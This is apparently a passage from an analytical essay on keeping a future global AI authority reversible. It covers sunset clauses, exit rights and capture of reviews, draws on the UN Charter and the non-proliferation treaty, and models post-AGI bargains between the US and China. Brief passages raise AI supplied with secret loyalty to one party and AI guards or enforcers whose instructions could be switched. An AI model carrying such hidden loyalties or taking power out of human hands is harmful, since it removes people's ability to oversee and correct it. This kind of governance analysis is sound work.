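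He also accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed with him about the slogans.

The public positions are closer than this suggests. Castro notes that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and both men's companies sell AI that does increasingly complex work on its own. They agree that AI should not govern, but it is less clear when the work an AI does would count as governing.

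Neyman's watchman would be governing, because it would decide what counted as an invasion and overrule states by force. The comparison with self-driving cars is also weak, because regulators can study millions of journeys before they trust a car, but nobody could test a watchman under real conditions before putting it in charge of the world. An AI that only searched for hidden weapons and reported to human officials would be closer to performing a task. It would need much less trust because people would still decide whether to use force, though they might decide too late.

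## How a global authority could be kept reversible

An arrangement is reversible if the people who live under it can change or end it in practice, not just on paper. The Soviet Union's constitutions gave its republics the right to secede, but none could use it until the central government was falling apart in 1990 and 1991. Governments could retire Neyman's watchman only if all the major powers agreed, so any one of them could keep it in place.

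To use such a right, members have to notice that something has gone wrong, agree on a remedy in time and make the authority comply. They also have to be able to manage without the authority. If it ran all the advanced AI that hospitals and power grids depended on, members might vote to dissolve it but be afraid to go through with it. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan to spread atomic plants among countries was meant partly to address this problem, as are shared kill switches and divided model weights.

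### Sunset clauses and renegotiation

A sunset clause ends a law or institution at a set time unless its members renew it, so the people who want to keep it have to win a vote, rather than those who want change. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill recommends such clauses for all major new laws and institutions, perhaps with a 20-year term. He thinks they especially suit AI rights and the use of space, where nobody yet knows what a good decision would be. Thomas Jefferson wanted something similar, telling James Madison that every constitution and law "naturally expires at the end of 19 years".

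Twenty years could be far too long if AI compressed centuries of change into a decade. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could expire after the world had done a set amount of computation. With a limit of 1,000 times the computation done in the founding year, the law would last about ten years if computation doubled each year, but only about four if it grew tenfold each year. However, an authority with the power to restrict computation could extend its own term by keeping computation low.

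Renewal can also become routine. American national emergencies end after a year unless the president renews them. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades. And a sunset clause does not undo what an institution did while it existed. A temporary authority could still choose the values of the first superintelligence or give away other star systems.

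Scheduled renegotiation keeps the institution going while its members rewrite the rules. Forethought's note on AGI and world government recommends that an AGI project start under explicitly interim rules, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after some years. By then its members would have had longer to think and could use AGI to help them. But if one member had become much stronger, the new rules would reflect its greater power, and all the members might race to improve their positions as the date approached.

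The trigger could also be an event, such as AI crossing defined capability thresholds. Forethought has proposed a convention that would begin at that point, with the United States pausing frontier development for a month while countries drafted treaties. The negotiation would happen at the right time only if governments could agree on when AI had crossed the thresholds. A month is also very little time to design institutions that might last for centuries.

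### Amendment, exit and limits on power

Amendment rules determine how much agreement a change needs. A threshold that is too low lets a temporary majority abolish the safeguards, including the sunset clause, while members facing one that is too high may be stuck with a bad rule or break the law to escape it. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, required all 13 states to approve any amendment. The framers of its replacement ignored this requirement and let the new constitution take effect once nine states had ratified it. The old government was too weak to stop them, but a global authority with a monopoly of force could stop members who tried the same thing.

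A right to leave lets a state protect itself without having to persuade the other members. It is worth more to states that can prosper alone than to those that would lose their supply of chips or their security by leaving. The states that most need restraint can also use it. Germany left the League of Nations in 1933 and by 1939 had occupied the Rhineland, Austria and Czechoslovakia. A notice period gives the remaining members time to react. Under the Paris climate agreement, no state could give notice for the first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. With AI, a year might be long enough for the departing state to develop transformative AI before the others.

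A narrow mandate reduces the damage if nobody can reverse a global authority. An agency whose only power is to stop large training runs cannot lawfully impose a religion or draw borders. But a narrow mandate does not stop a government from misusing the access given to the agency's inspectors, especially in an emergency.

Separating powers makes an authority harder to capture. One body could write the rules, another inspect and a third decide on penalties. The separation fails if the same two governments appoint all three, or if all three depend on AI from one supplier that has secretly trained it to obey someone. MacAskill recommends that militaries buy AI from several providers for this reason, and that several branches of government oversee the AI. Even then, a court can restrain an enforcement agency only if the agency's forces would refuse an illegal order.

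### What capture does to a review

Suppose an authority adopts a bad rule and its members review it every 20 years. If each review has a 30% chance of correcting the rule, the rule has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of surviving five reviews. If the people who benefit from the rule capture the review process and cut the chance of correction to 2%, the rule's chance of surviving five reviews rises to about 90% (0.98⁵). It would then take about 88 reviews, or 1,760 years, for its chance of survival to fall to 17%.

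More frequent reviews would help little after capture. The rule would still have an 82% chance of surviving ten captured reviews in a century. If the first two of five reviews took place before the capture, though, its chance of surviving all five would be only 46%. An early first review is especially valuable because the beneficiaries have had less time to entrench themselves. These figures assume that one failed review does not make the next more likely to fail, which is probably optimistic.

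### Intelsat, the UN Charter and the non-proliferation treaty

Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill takes as a model for AGI, renegotiated its terms as promised. Its 1964 agreements required the United States to convene a conference on permanent agreements, which opened in February 1969. Japan and Australia proposed a compromise in 1970, and the new terms took effect in February 1973. Besides capping American votes, they ended the American company COMSAT's management of the system, with a transition until 1979, and created a procedure for setting up separate regional systems.

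The United States gave up this power partly because it had never expected to keep it. According to Forethought's history, all the parties expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans accepted weak terms in 1964 in return for a better bargaining position later. The Americans wanted speed and control over the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite type, and tried to make the interim period as long as possible. A country leading in AGI might expect its lead to grow, which would give it much less reason to promise a renegotiation or to keep that promise.

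Article 109 of the UN Charter also allows for a conference to review the whole Charter. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call one, and no permanent member can veto the call. In 1955 it took only a simple majority of the Assembly and seven Council members. The Assembly decided that a conference should take place "at an appropriate time", and the Council agreed, although the Soviet Union voted against. A committee open to every member then spent 12 years failing to choose a date (Sharei 2026, *Reviving Article 109*). In 1967 the Assembly kept the committee but no longer gave it a deadline to report.

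The conference to review the UN Charter has still not taken place, although no state could veto the decision to hold it. The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* expected open opposition in 1955 only from the Soviet bloc, but reported that many Commonwealth, western European, Scandinavian and neutral states had reservations about deciding so soon. The Charter would stay in force if they waited. A sunset clause would have given them a reason not to wait, but it might also have ended the UN during the Cold War.

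Any amendment that a conference proposed would face a harder test, because 129 of the 193 members would have to ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, as Ryan (2026) notes in *Reviewing the UN Charter*. Such an amendment can still pass. When the Assembly voted in 1963 to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15, France and the Soviet Union voted against and the United States and Britain abstained, yet all four ratified the change within 20 months. Sharei attributes this to political pressure from a UN whose membership had more than doubled. But the enlargement did not affect the veto, and a permanent member has much more to lose from giving that up.

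The UN Charter preserved some arrangements that were close to accidental. According to van der Merwe's *Research note on the UN Charter*, France became a permanent member of the Security Council largely because Churchill wanted another European power to balance American influence, and the French had to be persuaded to accept. Brazil, India and South Africa called for a review conference in 2024, and Japan's prime minister told the General Assembly in September 2026 that members should review the Charter. Ryan thinks a conference would be worthwhile even if it produced no amendments, because it could put public pressure on the permanent members and agree on how to interpret existing rules.

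The nuclear non-proliferation treaty came closest to having a sunset clause. It took effect in 1970 and required a conference after 25 years to decide whether to continue it indefinitely or extend it for one or more fixed periods. The conference could not choose to let it lapse at once. Many countries without nuclear weapons feared that an indefinite extension would let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons forever and escape accountability for disarming. Rauf and Johnson (1995) counted about 80 countries that supported indefinite extension in the opening debate and 10 that opposed it.

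*The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes a bargain that Indonesia and South Africa proposed over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A Canadian diplomat called its aim "permanence with accountability". The treaty became permanent, and in return members strengthened the conferences that reviewed it every five years. Members also agreed on goals for disarmament, including a treaty to ban nuclear tests by 1996, and endorsed a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

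The NPT's permanence has lasted better than the accountability that was meant to accompany it. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time, but it has never entered into force. The NPT review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock, as those in 2015 and 2022 had (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Because the NPT is now permanent, states without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to withhold an extension. They can still leave on three months' notice, but most would be less safe if the NPT collapsed, so a threat to leave is not very credible.

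A more favorable reading is that the trial period worked. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), by the political scientist Barbara Koremenos, uses the treaty as a case study. It argues that states unsure how an agreement will affect them can limit its duration, learn from experience and then renegotiate. By 1995, experience had persuaded most members that the treaty should continue. Both readings can be true, since a state may be glad that a treaty survives and still regret giving up its best means of pressing for better terms.

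### How long institutions last

The record of national constitutions gives some reason to doubt that a world government would be permanent. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, examines constitutions written since 1789 and estimates that half last no longer than about 19 years. Constitutions that are easier to amend tend to last longer, as do those that include more groups and go into more detail. Letting people change an institution's rules can therefore help it survive, because they have less reason to overthrow it.

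International organisations are more durable, but Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that more than a third of those founded since 1815 had ended. External shocks such as wars were a leading cause, and organisations that were new, small or decentralised were more likely to end. In a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security, Koremenos found that states are more likely to limit a treaty's duration when they are uncertain about its future effects. The effects of AI are unusually uncertain, so governments might accept a time limit on an AI treaty more readily than on most others.

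This evidence is a poor guide to an authority that used loyal AI to protect itself. It would probably also be large and centralised, and if it worked, it would prevent the wars that have destroyed other organisations. The evidence is a much better guide to a treaty body with inspectors, because such a body would resemble the organisations in the data.

### Why an authority may need to last

An authority that is too easy to dissolve may not do its job, because a state that gives up its AGI project wants assurance that its rival will not restart one after the next election. Suppose five nuclear powers have to renew an authority unanimously every 20 years, and each independently has a 90% chance of supporting each renewal. The authority has a 59% chance of surviving one renewal and a 7% chance of surviving five. If only three of the five had to agree, its chance of surviving five renewals would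 be 96%, but the other two might have to live indefinitely under rules they opposed.

An authority also has to last if it is to prevent lock-in. Suppose that when no authority is there to stop it, there is a 1% chance each year that someone seizes permanent power. The risk is then about 5% over a five-year lapse and 63% over a century. *AGI and Lock-in* argues more generally that a society with any fixed yearly chance of entering a permanent state will almost certainly enter one eventually. Some stability may therefore be necessary to keep bad values from becoming permanent later.

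Finnveden and colleagues' idea of an institution that can be changed only in endorsed ways is meant to combine this stability with reversibility. People could change it by voting or moral reflection, but not by force, bribery or tampering with its AI. Germany's constitution has a somewhat similar structure. Article 79 forbids amendments that would abolish the protection of human dignity or the basic principles of democracy and federalism, but lets two-thirds majorities amend the rest. Under Article 146, the whole constitution would end if the German people freely adopted another.

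Choosing the sources of change and keeping them genuine is difficult. If voters can abolish elections, one bad vote could be final, but if they can't, the founders have permanently decided that question for them. An AI more persuasive than any politician could decide election results even if the voting process stayed intact. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that protecting an open procedure might require some of the same techniques as locking in particular values. If a government had installed incorruptible AI guards that obeyed the voters, it would need to change only one instruction to make them obey the president instead.

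### The long reflection

The proposal known as the long reflection endorses change that comes from moral reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe, then deliberate before doing anything irreversible. Toby Ord, who supports the idea, expects ordinary life to go on alongside the debate. The argument for waiting is that even a 1,000-year delay is tiny compared with the millions of years civilisation could last, while a mistake might affect all of them.

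Robin Hanson objects that preventing every irreversible change would take very intrusive coordination, but this applies mainly to the strictest versions of a long reflection. A narrower version could allow most social change and forbid only a few things, such as claiming other star systems or building an AI that nobody could overrule. Someone would still have to enforce these prohibitions for centuries, however, and that authority could decide who took part in the debate and when it ended.

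People may also never agree. They have argued for centuries about whether happiness is the only thing that matters without settling it, and there is no obvious test for when reflection has gone far enough. Finnveden and colleagues describe how a society could first make itself stable and then slowly become more confident in its values, until it was very unlikely to depart from them. Lock-in might not happen at any particular moment. They add that the same could happen if only a small group held power. Its members might sincerely believe they were reflecting on behalf of humanity while everyone else waited for their conclusions.

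### Bargains that cannot wait

The opposing case is that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares them to insurance, which a homeowner has to buy before a fire. In its main example, the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could instead agree beforehand to take 5,000 each.

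Both governments are risk-averse in this example, and value resources by their logarithm, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. For a government with a chance *p* of winning, the gamble is worth the same as a guaranteed

10,000*ᵖ* × 1¹⁻*ᵖ* = 10,000*ᵖ* units.

At even odds this is 100 units, so a guaranteed 5,000 is 50 times better. As one side pulls ahead, it demands more, and there is less to gain from a deal.

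| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

The leader would accept an even split until its chance of winning reached about 92%. Once it was certain to win, it would have no selfish reason to share anything. Forethought also argues that a world with two powerful systems would be better than one ruled by a single autocrat, because people could compare the two systems, which could also trade with each other.

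This conflicts with sunset clauses. If the two governments agreed to share equally but reopened the terms after 20 years, and the United States by then had a 99% chance of winning, China could end up with little more than 1 unit, losing its insurance just when it needed it. Forethought discusses time-limited deals and suggests that a provision for review after 30 years may have made the 1959 Antarctic Treaty possible. But no signatory expected to become powerful enough in those 30 years to ignore the others.

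The case for the deal depends on how governments value power. A government that cared equally about every unit would value the gamble at 5,000.5 units and very slightly prefer it to the deal. A regime that wanted to spread its ideology across the galaxy might think this way. The negotiators might also misjudge what they were giving up. Forethought cites 1990s Russia, where the government gave citizens vouchers for shares of the national wealth and most sold them almost immediately for trivial sums. Forethought suggests letting an impartial body cancel deals that were clearly misconceived when the parties made them, though a power that later regretted a deal would have an incentive to claim it was one of these.

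Forethought generally defends such deals on the grounds that they benefit the parties and hurt nobody else. That is doubtful when two governments divide the future between them, because nearly four-fifths of humanity lives in other countries. Giving every country a share would preserve the gains from insurance, but negotiating with more parties would take longer.

Enforcement is the other serious problem. A commenter on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* points out that powerful states have often broken promises they made when they were weaker. Forethought suggests that the two sides of a deal could grow at the same rate, so that neither could ever defeat the other. They could also install AI systems that would punish their own government for cheating, or build a joint military force under AI control. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but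 is more hopeful than not. The stronger these mechanisms were, the harder it would be for later generations to change a bad deal.

A smaller promise could secure much of the benefit while leaving more of the future open. Suppose the winner in the same example has to guarantee the loser only 10% of the resources. The gamble is then worth as much to each side as receiving 3,000 units for certain, compared with 100 with no deal and 5,000 with an even split. Even a 1% guarantee raises its value to 995. Governments could therefore make a modest minimum share permanent and put a time limit on nearly everything else. The weaker side would still need a way to enforce that share, such as control over part of the world's chips, and would need it before the race was decided.
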